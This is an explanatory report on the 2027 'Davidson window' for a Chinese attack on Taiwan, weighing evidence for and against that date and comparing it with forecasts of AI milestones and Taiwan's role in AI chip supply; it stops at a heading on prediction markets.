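# The 2027 Taiwan Invasion Window and Forecast AI Milestones

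## What are the 2027 date and the AI milestones?

American officials give 2027 as the date by which China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should be able to take Taiwan by force. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people that China claims as part of its territory. AI milestones are forecast advances in artificial intelligence, each with a predicted date, such as AI systems matching people at most intellectual work. Some prominent forecasters expect the biggest of these advances in the same few years. The two timelines are also connected because factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the advanced chips that the leading AI systems run on. A government that expects an AI breakthrough might therefore see it as a reason to fight over Taiwan sooner, to wait, or to hold back.

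The 2027 date concerns military readiness. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned that China might move against Taiwan within six years, and that period is now called the Davidson window. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a yearly report to Congress, lists three goals for the PLA to meet by 2027: "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, a "strategic counterbalance" to American nuclear and other strategic power, and "strategic deterrence and control" over other countries in the region. These goals do not commit China to attack in 2027, or at all.

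### Taiwan's status and American policy

China's Qing empire took Taiwan in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895 after losing a war. Japan held the island until 1945, when the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over. In 1949 that government lost a civil war to the Communists and retreated to Taiwan, and the Communists founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, traces this history up to the island's first direct presidential election in 1996. Taiwan still calls itself the Republic of China. The People's Republic claims the island but has never controlled it, as another Congressional Research Service brief (2026) notes.

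Xi Jinping, China's leader, has said that Beijing will try to take control of Taiwan peacefully, but he refuses to rule out force. The Department of Defense thinks Beijing's position has hardened in recent years, partly because several major Chinese statements in 2024 and 2025 left out the word "peaceful". The omission is weak evidence by itself, and the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office later repeated that peaceful unification remains the basic policy.

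The United States recognised the government in Taipei as the government of China until the start of 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing and moved to end its defence treaty with Taiwan. In the accompanying communiqué, Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it, which falls short of agreeing with that position. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, the United States takes no side on who is sovereign over the island and treats its final status as undetermined. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supply Taiwan with arms for its defence and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but leaves open whether American forces would fight.

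This silence is the policy of strategic ambiguity. Beijing has to reckon with American intervention, but Taipei cannot count on it, especially if Taipei provokes the crisis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes an implicit condition for intervention, which is that Washington must judge Beijing, not Taipei, to be at fault. The Brookings Institution's *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that Washington adopted such policies when relations with China looked like a fragile partnership, and should re-examine them now that the two countries are hostile rivals.

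Presidents have strained the formula by sounding both more and less willing to defend Taiwan. Joe Biden said more than once that the United States would defend it. Donald Trump, after meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, told reporters that Xi had asked whether he would defend the island and that he had replied, "I don't talk about that". He also called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "negotiating chip" with China. According to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026), the package still awaited his approval when he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

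Stated US policy on Taiwan has changed little. The 2025 US National Security Strategy, quoted in the March edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), makes deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch", meaning clear military superiority. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any change of policy after the May summit. The American ambassador to China did the same after Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) cites Chinese state media as reporting that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. "Does not support" is the established wording, but Xi would apparently prefer "opposes", which would bring Washington closer to Beijing's position.

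### The forms an attack could take

People who discuss a Chinese attack on Taiwan usually mean an invasion. Beijing also has other ways to use force, which differ in who carries them out and how risky they are.

An invasion means landing troops on the main island. The PLA would have to win control of the air and sea, break through the shore defences, hold a beachhead, and keep supplying it across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. The U.S. Department of Defense ranks a large landing among the most difficult operations the PLA could attempt. An invasion is also the most decisive option, because the others depend on Taiwan's government giving in.

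In a blockade, the PLA would stop ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan for weeks or months to force a surrender or a negotiation. It could also use missile strikes and sea mines. The pressure would come from Taiwan's dependence on imports. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy and 70 percent of its food. It also reports that the stocks of coal and natural gas for power stations would last less than two months. Those power stations also supply Taiwan's chip factories.

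A quarantine looks similar on a map, but the coast guard leads it and the navy stays in the background. In an example from CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" and gives shipping companies 48 hours to comply. More than ten patrol vessels then wait off Kaohsiung, which handled an estimated 57 percent of Taiwan's maritime trade in 2022. Over a week they stop and search one or two ships. Food and medicine still get through. Beijing can consider the operation a success if around three quarters of the shipping companies file the paperwork, since the aim is to show who controls access to the island. Washington would find it awkward to respond with warships. In a CSIS survey, only 13 percent of American experts were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine.

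China could also seize one or more of the outlying islands that Taipei governs. Kinmen and Matsu lie just off the Chinese coast, Penghu lies in the strait, and Pratas and Itu Aba are in the South China Sea. Asia Society's *Taiwan Strait Crises* finds that seizing any of them would be far less risky than an invasion or a full blockade. A US intelligence report warned in 2025 that China might take such islands to intimidate Taipei (Rai 2025, *China could seize Taiwan's outlying islands, US intelligence report warns*).

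These categories overlap. The Department of Defense expects that a blockade might include seizing offshore islands. It also lists two further options: a campaign of missile and air strikes without a landing, and "coercion short of war", which despite its name could involve cyberattacks and limited strikes. Forecasts are often narrower. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US intelligence agencies judged that China did not plan to invade in 2027. A quarantine that year would not prove that judgement wrong. Anyone comparing probabilities of "an attack" therefore needs to check which of these events each forecaster meant, especially because CSIS considered a quarantine more likely in the near term than either a blockade or an invasion.

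### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, call the term loosely defined. Two forecasters could therefore agree about what present systems can do and still date AGI years apart. One might mean a system that can pass expert examinations in every field, while the other might mean one that can do an office job for a year without supervision.

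Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses on its military implications and describes it as a way to speed up all later military innovation. The paper's examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure and sensors that could find submarines carrying nuclear missiles. A state that alone had superintelligence might gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" on power, in which even nuclear weapons would no longer protect its rivals. Whether AI would deliver such weapons, and how fast, is open to dispute, but governments' beliefs about this matter a good deal to the likelihood of war.

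Many forecasts include another milestone before superintelligence, the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who build AI. They propose a change to a model, write the code, run the experiment and keep what works, and the improved model then does the next round. If each round is faster than the last, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one. Computing power would still limit the pace, because a laboratory with a thousand brilliant automated researchers but too few chips could not test most of their ideas.

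Compute is the usual name for that computing power. AI developers need it along with data and algorithms, and they use it both to train models and to run them for users. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's strength will depend on both how good its systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A country with fewer chips would therefore close only part of the gap by stealing a rival's best model.

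### How an AI chip gets made

It takes four steps to turn an idea for an AI chip into working compute.

1. Design. Engineers lay out the chip's circuits in software. American firms, above all Nvidia, design nearly all of the most powerful AI chips.
2. Fabrication. A factory prints the circuits onto discs of silicon, layer upon layer, with machines that project the pattern in light. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for Nvidia, mostly in Taiwan.
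3. Packaging. Workers and machines cut the discs into separate chips and mount each one close to fast memory, so that data can move between them quickly. Much of this work also happens in Taiwan.
4. Installation. Server makers build the packaged chips into computers, and operators link thousands of these in data centres with their own power and cooling.

Taiwan's role in the middle of this chain is hard to replace. TSMC opened an advanced plant in Arizona in late 2024 and began making chips there for Nvidia's processors the next year. But in August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that chips from Arizona would still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging until TSMC had built up its packaging capacity in the United States. They thought any meaningful American independence from Taiwan's chip industry was unlikely before 2030. A war would threaten the supply of new chips, though those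 already in American data centres would keep running.

China has its own chip designers and factories, but their products lag behind. American export controls limit its access to the best foreign chips and to the machines that print them.

### Closing and opening windows

A government has a closing window when it expects force to become less effective or bring heavier losses after a certain time, and an opening window when it expects the opposite. For Beijing, force means anything from a quarantine to an invasion. For Washington, it mostly means fighting to defend Taiwan, though Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders might also consider sabotaging a rival's AI projects or attacking its data centres.

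AI could bear on either kind of window in either capital, which gives four possible lines of reasoning.

| | Closing window | Opening window |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | China should cut off American access to Taiwan's chips before the United States builds a decisive AI lead or enough factories of its own. | A stronger PLA, with military AI among its tools, could take Taiwan more cheaply now that American weapons stocks and resolve look depleted. |
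| Washington | The United States should confront China, or disrupt its AI projects, before Chinese AI makes that too dangerous. | An American lead in AI would make it easier to defend Taiwan and to defeat the PLA. |

An opening window can give leaders a reason to wait at first and a reason to act later. If they expect their AI to transform their forces in three years, they have reason to avoid a war until then and less reason to hold back afterwards. A government can also see one window opening while another closes. Chinese leaders, for example, might believe that the PLA improves every year while their chance to slow American AI shrinks.

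The two capitals' windows also depend on each other. If both governments expected a large American lead, that forecast could encourage Washington to be patient but alarm Beijing. AI would still be only one of their considerations. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who argue that Beijing's window is closing, think politics will remain the main factor in any Chinese decision about Taiwan.

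## Is 2027 a real window for an attack on Taiwan?

The public evidence suggests that Xi wants the PLA to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, but it does not show that he has picked that year, or any other, for an attack. Since 2021, American officials have often failed to distinguish a readiness goal from a plan to attack, and most of the argument about the date depends on that difference.

### Where the date comes from

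Davidson gave his warning on 9 March 2021, shortly before he retired, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing largely about funding, where he wanted Congress to back a $4.6 billion programme to strengthen American forces in the Pacific. According to the transcript, Senator Dan Sullivan listed China's recent conduct, including a border conflict with India, an economic embargo on Australia and the crushing of dissent in Hong Kong, and asked how it affected Davidson's timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson replied that China seemed to be moving up its 2050 target for supplanting the United States. He said Taiwan was one of China's ambitions before then, and that the threat was "manifest during this decade", more precisely within six years.

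Davidson based this on the ships, aircraft and rockets China was fielding and on its behaviour towards its neighbours. He mentioned no Chinese order or plan in his answer. "Manifest" could mean either that China would be able to attack by 2027 or that it would probably do so. Beijing accused him the next day of trying to "hype up" the threat to inflate American defence spending, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. He was asking for money, but his warning could still be right.

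China had set its own 2027 target five months earlier, in October 2020, when the Communist Party's Central Committee called on the PLA to reach its "centenary goal" by the hundredth anniversary of the army's founding. The committee also called for faster, combined progress in mechanisation (modern vehicles, ships and aircraft), "informatisation" (the networks that connect them to sensors and commanders) and "intelligentisation" (the use of AI, for example to sift intelligence, advise commanders and steer unmanned weapons). The passage on the centenary goal does not mention Taiwan or give a test for when a force counts as intelligentised.

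American readings of the goal connect it to Taiwan. The Pentagon's December 2025 report concluded that Beijing expects that by the end of 2027 its forces will be able to win a war over Taiwan (Breaking Defense, *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). The same report lists military AI, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles among the technologies China is developing faster (quoted in Deseret News, 2026). AI is therefore part of the PLA's modernisation, but the 2027 goal does not require AGI or anything close to it.

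The third source of the date is William Burns, then director of the CIA, who said in February 2023 that the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had told the PLA "to be ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion". Burns added that the order did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or in any particular year. *2027「戴維森窗口」將至* (吳賜山, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, repeats this caveat, but others have left it out. The Washington Times (2026) attributed a much stronger claim to Burns, that an assault was a matter of when and not if. Outsiders cannot check the intelligence Burns cited, and China has never publicly confirmed the order.

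### Capability, orders, intentions and decisions

People who cite 2027 may mean that the PLA will be able to take Taiwan by then, that Xi has ordered it to be ready, that he intends to use force around then, or that he has already decided to attack. Burns's statement is direct evidence of an order. It is weaker evidence of capability, because armies miss deadlines, and even weaker evidence of intention, because governments prepare for many wars they would rather not fight.

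Preparing forces for 2027 doesn't imply an intention to start a war that year, and the US Army is an example. General Ronald Clark, who commands it in the Pacific, was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare his testimony. On 27 October 2026, Clark said the Davidson window was still relevant for his command. He meant a deadline for American forces to be ready, not a forecast of war, according to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). His command has been rotating troops, equipment and supplies through islands closer to China, and it plans to continue after 2027.

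An earlier Chinese deadline may already have passed without a war. Jim Fanell, a former intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times that Xi and his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had both ordered the PLA to be able to take Taiwan by 2020. Fanell thinks war is increasingly likely because the PLA has added so much since then. But if he is right about the order, the episode shows that a readiness date is a poor guide to the date of an attack.

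Even capability is a matter of degree. Admiral Sam Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, said on 5 December 2026 that he had always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date". *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports him saying that the better question was how confident China had become. Paparo thinks the PLA was always preparing for a war of necessity, one that Beijing would feel forced to fight, and that its goal is to be ready for a war of choice. Readiness for a war of choice is a much higher standard, because Beijing could wait until it expected to win. If it believed Taiwan was about to declare independence, it might attack even with forces it considered inadequate.

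### The case for taking the date seriously

Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, treats 2027 as a real deadline. In *Coercive Annexation of Taiwan by the People's Republic of China*, a 2024 paper presented by Franklin (2024), he and Gabriel Collins of Rice University argue that Xi has ordered a set of military options against Taiwan and that the PLA is building them. The paper quotes testimony from Admiral John Aquilino, who held the Pacific command between Davidson and Paparo, that "all indications" pointed to the PLA meeting Xi's directive. Collins and Erickson expect Beijing to attempt annexation before the end of the decade unless the United States invests substantially in deterrence. By annexation they mean taking control through the threat or use of force, which could stop short of an invasion. They regard 2027 as the year the options become available and see the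 danger lasting until about 2030.

The turmoil in the PLA's leadership has not changed Erickson's mind. In *Latest Pentagon Report*, Erickson (2026) reviews the Pentagon's latest report and stresses its finding that China was still making progress towards the 2027 goal despite extensive purges of officers and defence officials.

Gregory Moore makes a bolder prediction in *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, published in a journal of the US Air Force's Air University. He considers 13 factors that Xi might weigh, and whether each makes waiting better or worse for China. Only two favour waiting: the PLA would be better prepared, and a struggling economy encourages caution. The other 11 favour acting sooner, including the Taiwanese public's declining sense of being Chinese, China's ageing population, growing American support for Taiwan, and a Chinese lead in hypersonic anti-ship missiles that the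 United States is trying to close. Moore concludes that an invasion is likely within one to three years, and more likely than not before the party congress of October 2027.

The count of 11 to two exaggerates the case. Eight of the 11 factors form four pairs, each describing one trend from two sides: China's missile lead and the American effort to end it, the two factors on chips, the two on American commitment to Taiwan, and the two on hostility between Washington and Beijing. Counting each pair once leaves seven factors. Moore also concedes that demographic decline may matter little for the next few years, so it is weak evidence about 2027. The factors also differ in importance. If Xi thought an invasion would fail, lack of readiness could outweigh everything else on the list. Moore gives no calculation that turns the count into a probability above one half.

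Some of Moore's factors have also changed. He argues that when relations with Washington are poor, Beijing has less to lose by attacking. Trump and Xi have since met three times in 2026, and Trump has held up a large arms package for Taiwan. By Moore's reasoning, better relations give Beijing more to lose, and slower growth in American support for Taiwan gives it less reason to hurry. Xi might still see a distracted or half-hearted Washington as an opportunity, but that is a different argument from Moore's.

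Moore's best point is that Xi could believe the PLA is ready when it isn't. Xi has removed many senior officers, and those who remain have good reason to tell him what he wants to hear. Even accurate outside estimates of Chinese capability may therefore fail to predict what he does.

### The case against

John Culver, who spent 35 years in American intelligence and was a leading CIA analyst of East Asia, reads 2027 as the deadline for the PLA to have the equipment that would make a major war possible. He points out that when he was writing, about two years before that date, the PLA had never held a realistic exercise with all the forces that an amphibious landing or a blockade would need. Without such exercises, large units would have to coordinate for the first time under fire. But he expects surprising new equipment to appear as the deadline approaches, and he thinks it will get harder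 to distinguish a show of proficiency from preparations for an attack.

Three researchers at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubt the whole invasion scenario. Grazier, Siebens and Rawlins (2025), in *Rethinking the Threat*, give four reasons why Beijing is unlikely to try it:

- A war with the United States could turn nuclear.
- Defeat could discredit the Communist Party and end any hope of unification. Casualties would also be hard to justify in a country where many young soldiers are only children.
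- War and sanctions would endanger an export trade worth $3.41 trillion in 2023.
- The operation would be larger and more complex than the Normandy landings of 1944, for which the Allies used nearly 7,000 vessels. After landing, the PLA would face dense cities along the west coast and mountains over almost 60 percent of the island.

Grazier and colleagues consider the military reason the weakest of the four, because a government willing to accept enough losses can overcome most military obstacles. They rely more on the political and economic costs, and on a survey from 2020 and 2021 in which younger Chinese respondents tended to be less willing to fight. They think the greatest deterrent may lie inside China rather than in Washington. They also suspect American officials of inflating the threat to justify budgets, and Beijing made a similar accusation against Davidson.

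Most of the reasons Grazier and colleagues give for doubting an invasion apply in any year. Nuclear weapons, export dependence and Taiwan's mountains will still be there in 2035, so they lower the estimated chance of an invasion without showing whether 2027 is more dangerous than other years. Leaders also sometimes accept such risks, as in the paper's own example of Vladimir Putin, who invaded Ukraine in 2022. The argument applies less to a quarantine or limited strikes, which Grazier and colleagues acknowledge Beijing may see as less risky.

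A CSIS survey from late 2023 suggests the same. CSIS asked 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts whether China could then carry out particular operations against Taiwan. Only about a quarter of the Americans and under a fifth of the Taiwanese thought it could carry out an amphibious invasion, while most in both groups thought it could manage a quarantine or a blockade. The respondents were selected specialists, not a random sample. CSIS asked them about China's capability at the time, not whether Xi would attack in 2027, so headlines that present the results as odds of war are misleading. The survey is also three years old, a long time in the PLA's build-up.

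Investment on the Chinese side of the strait is weaker evidence that Beijing is patient. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) describes new railways, industrial parks and an expanding airport in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. The airport is about three kilometres from Kinmen, which Taipei governs. Liu doubts that a government expecting war soon would make these investments. But an army can also use airports and railways, and local officials who approve industrial parks are unlikely to know Xi's military plans.

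### How the official view changed in 2026

In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged that China's leaders did "not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. It expected Beijing to spend 2026 trying to create the conditions for unification without a war. It also judged that the PLA was probably making "steady but uneven" progress, and that Chinese officials recognised that an invasion would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. However, Beijing publicly treats unification as a requirement for "national rejuvenation" by 2049.

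This judgement is compatible with what Burns said, since a leader can order his army to be ready without planning to use it. The Arms Control Association says the judgement contradicts a widespread interpretation of his statement. The word "currently" leaves room for Xi to change his mind. The judgement also covers only an invasion, which the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, criticises. When reporters in Beijing asked about the assessment, a government spokeswoman again refused to rule out force.

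Several former American officials thought the agencies had underplayed the danger. Carl Schuster, a retired naval officer with experience in military intelligence, told The Washington Times that even if China had no set date, it might decide between 2027 and 2030 that the time was right to attack. He recalled that American leaders misjudged Japan's intentions before Pearl Harbor. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, worried that Xi might see American forces busy with the war in Iran and short of munitions, and that nobody around him would dare to object. Neither man produced evidence of a plan for 2027, but their objection was that a leader can make a plan faster than intelligence agencies can detect it.

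Politics may have influenced the wording too. The assessment came out as Trump was softening his tone towards China and preparing to visit Beijing. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the public version did not explain its reasoning. John Tkacik, a former State Department analyst, suspected that the assessment was written to avoid upsetting Beijing before the visit, but he thought its broad conclusion was probably right.

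On 1 October, Reuters reported that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, although Xi had not withdrawn the 2027 goal. Its sources were two current officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter, all anonymous. The two main reasons they gave were that Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed the PLA's preparations and that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028*, 2026). One official said that "way too many pieces" were not yet in place for such a difficult operation. The official also thought China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must succeed quickly, which makes readiness harder to achieve.

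The purges have reached the top of the PLA. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands it, once had seven members and now has two active ones, including Xi. Below that level, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) notes widespread removals of generals and admirals, some of them not previously public. An invasion needs experienced commanders who can coordinate ships, aircraft, missiles and landing troops, and replacements take time to learn the work. The purges therefore make a deliberate, well-prepared war less likely in the near term, but they also increase the risk of the bad advice that Moore fears. The Reuters sources suggest that the first effect is currently stronger, since they described Chinese military officials as dissatisfied with their own readiness, though those officials may not tell Xi this.

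Paparo's account in December sounds more alarming. He said that in 18 months China had added more than 30 naval combatants, 200 fighter aircraft and 800 ballistic missiles. He also called its 2026 training the largest and most integrated yet, and implied that the previous record was set in 2025. The Reuters sources described the 2025 exercises as smaller and less threatening than in previous years, with a modest recovery in 2026. Paparo and the sources may be describing different things, perhaps training across the whole PLA in his case and drills aimed at Taiwan in theirs. They also emphasise different parts of military power. Shipyards and missile factories can stay on schedule while the command structure is in disarray, so China could meet much of its equipment target for 2027 and still be unready to invade.

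### The political calendar of 2027 and 2028

The military deadline falls in the middle of a crowded political calendar.

| Date | Event | Possible effect on Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Centenary of the PLA | The readiness goal falls due. |
| Autumn 2027 | 21st Party Congress | Xi will probably secure a fourth term. Taking Taiwan would strengthen him, and a failed attempt could ruin him. |
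| January 2028 | Taiwan's presidential election | Some Chinese officials hope for a friendlier government. |
| November 2028 | US presidential election | American officials disagree about how much the result matters to Beijing. |
| January 2029 | End of Trump's term | Trump said in 2025 that Xi had told him China would not invade while he was in office. |

Moore thinks the congress gives Xi a motive to attack before October 2027, because a victory would silence his critics. This seems doubtful, because the congress is at least as good a reason for Xi to avoid a war that year. Culver expects him to win a fourth term anyway, and a leader who is likely to keep his job has little reason to jeopardize it with an operation his own officials consider very risky.

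Taiwan's election gives Beijing a stronger reason to wait. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses Taiwan's separate identity from China, is seeking a fourth consecutive term, and an attack in 2027 would end any chance Beijing has of dealing with a more accommodating government. This reason to wait lasts only until the election. The Reuters sources think Beijing may look increasingly to force if the DPP wins, particularly if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected. "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty," one of them said. On this view, the danger shifts to 2028 and beyond, and its severity depends partly on how Taiwan votes.

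### Would peace show that deterrence worked?

In a podcast in November 2026, Davidson said he hoped his warning had been wrong. If it was, he said, the measures that his old command had recommended and that the United States and other governments had taken must have worked. According to 吳賜山, he credited new American deployments, including medium-range missiles in the Philippines, and bigger exercises with Japan and Australia. He also cited Japan's decision to double its defence spending to 2 percent of GDP and Taiwan's extension of military service to a year. He still worried about slow arms deliveries to Taiwan, and *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong* (Altman, 2026) reports that he urged Washington to get weapons there before an invasion.

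His reply could well be true, but as it stands no outcome in 2027 could count against it, because he could take an attack as proof that the warning was right and peace as proof that people heeded it. Crediting deterrence requires showing that Beijing would otherwise have been likely to attack and that the measures changed its mind. Peace alone is just as consistent with China never having meant to attack by 2027, or having held back for unrelated reasons.

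Chinese records would be the best evidence. Davidson would have a strong case if they showed that Xi had approved an operation, or at least leaned towards one, and then shelved it after his generals reported on the missiles in the Philippines or Japan's rearmament. If 2027 turned out to have been only a target for training and procurement, the warning would look mistaken, at least as a forecast of attack. Such records may stay secret for decades. Intercepted communications or a well-placed defector could settle the question sooner, but the public intelligence assessment covers only China's current plans, not any it may have dropped.

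The two main reasons officials give for China's restraint in the Reuters report, the purges and Taiwan's election, have nothing to do with American deployments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives deterrence more credit in its March assessment, listing possible American intervention among the things Beijing will weigh and saying that it adds to the risk of failure. American power therefore seems to be one of several restraints, but there is little public evidence that the particular measures taken since 2021 were decisive.

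The Iran war drew American forces to the Middle East and used up Tomahawk missiles and Patriot interceptors, while Trump delayed arms for Taiwan. If American strength were the main thing holding Xi back, the risk of an invasion should have risen in 2026. Instead, American officials grew more confident that he would not invade before 2028. This counts somewhat against Davidson's explanation, but the war may not have weakened deterrence much. Altman quotes Paparo as saying that the United States had kept most of its anti-ship weapons, which would matter most around Taiwan, and that the war had not made China harder to deter. Watching American forces in action may even have made Chinese planners more cautious.

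Deterrence and unreadiness are also hard to separate. A PLA that expected to fight only Taiwan could be ready sooner than one that also had to defeat the US Navy, so American power may have delayed Chinese readiness by raising the standard the PLA has to meet. This is more plausible than Davidson's claim, but if it is right, the delay is due more to decades of American military strength than to the steps taken since his testimony.

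The years after 2027 should be a better test of deterrence. If the PLA rebuilds its command and rehearses a full-scale landing, and the DPP wins again, most of Beijing's present reasons for waiting will be gone. If China still does not attack, that will be much better evidence that deterrence works than a peaceful 2027 would be.

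## How far do the Taiwan and AI timelines overlap?

The two timelines still overlap because both are uncertain by several years, but their expected order changed during 2026, and the major AI milestones now look more likely to come before a war than after one. At the start of the year, people associated 2027 with a war over Taiwan, and some of the best-known AI forecasters did not expect superintelligence until the 2030s. By November, those forecasters expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. The Straits Times reported that American officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely and saw more danger after Taiwan's election in January 2028.

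### How the AI forecasts have moved

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that uses three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
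- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its meaning of AGI, which is stricter than matching ordinary people at most tasks.

In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they saw a 50 percent chance) were somewhat later. Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the schedule was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median was 2030 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder.

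The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. After several news articles covered the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their personal medians had shifted only gradually. Lifland's own forecast had differed from the earlier model's, which gave December 2028 for the milestone he expected in 2030.

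By spring the dates were getting earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the group's 2025 scenario. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. In an August update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75 percent pace and in early 2028 at a 60 percent pace.

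The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

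Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times. Their 2025 scenario reaches that level about five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November had been below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

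This depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' methods give dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods use Anthropic's reports about its own work, and METR's estimate also concerns Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusion. The forecast could also move back, since it moved this far in only three months.

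### Company heads, superforecasters and the record so far

When *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic has predicted AGI-level systems by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to clearly falsify that prediction by mid-2027, but it expects AI to perhaps double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027. If METR is right, Anthropic has already gone further, because doubling the pace of all AI progress takes more than doubling the speed of its engineers.

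Company heads have an interest in raising expectations, but their recent predictions have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Anyone who assumed that what company heads predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were further off.

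An August 2025 survey illustrates that caution. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was. Even assuming that AI would beat human researchers at month-long projects, experts gave a median answer of only about 20 percent and superforecasters about 18 percent. METR's recent estimate for Anthropic does not refute these forecasts, since a threefold acceleration is only the top of its range. But superforecasters' odds on a war may deserve more trust than their odds on AI, because they earned their reputation in geopolitics.

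As of late 2026, AI systems have reached none of the AI Futures Project's milestones, though they have made progress toward the first two. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. Kokotajlo suspects that this is an overestimate. In August he estimated that AI made their coding about twice as fast, whereas he would expect an Automated Coder to make it about 20 times as fast. In preliminary tests cited by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", or judging which experiments are worth running, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February.

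### What prediction markets say about Taiwan

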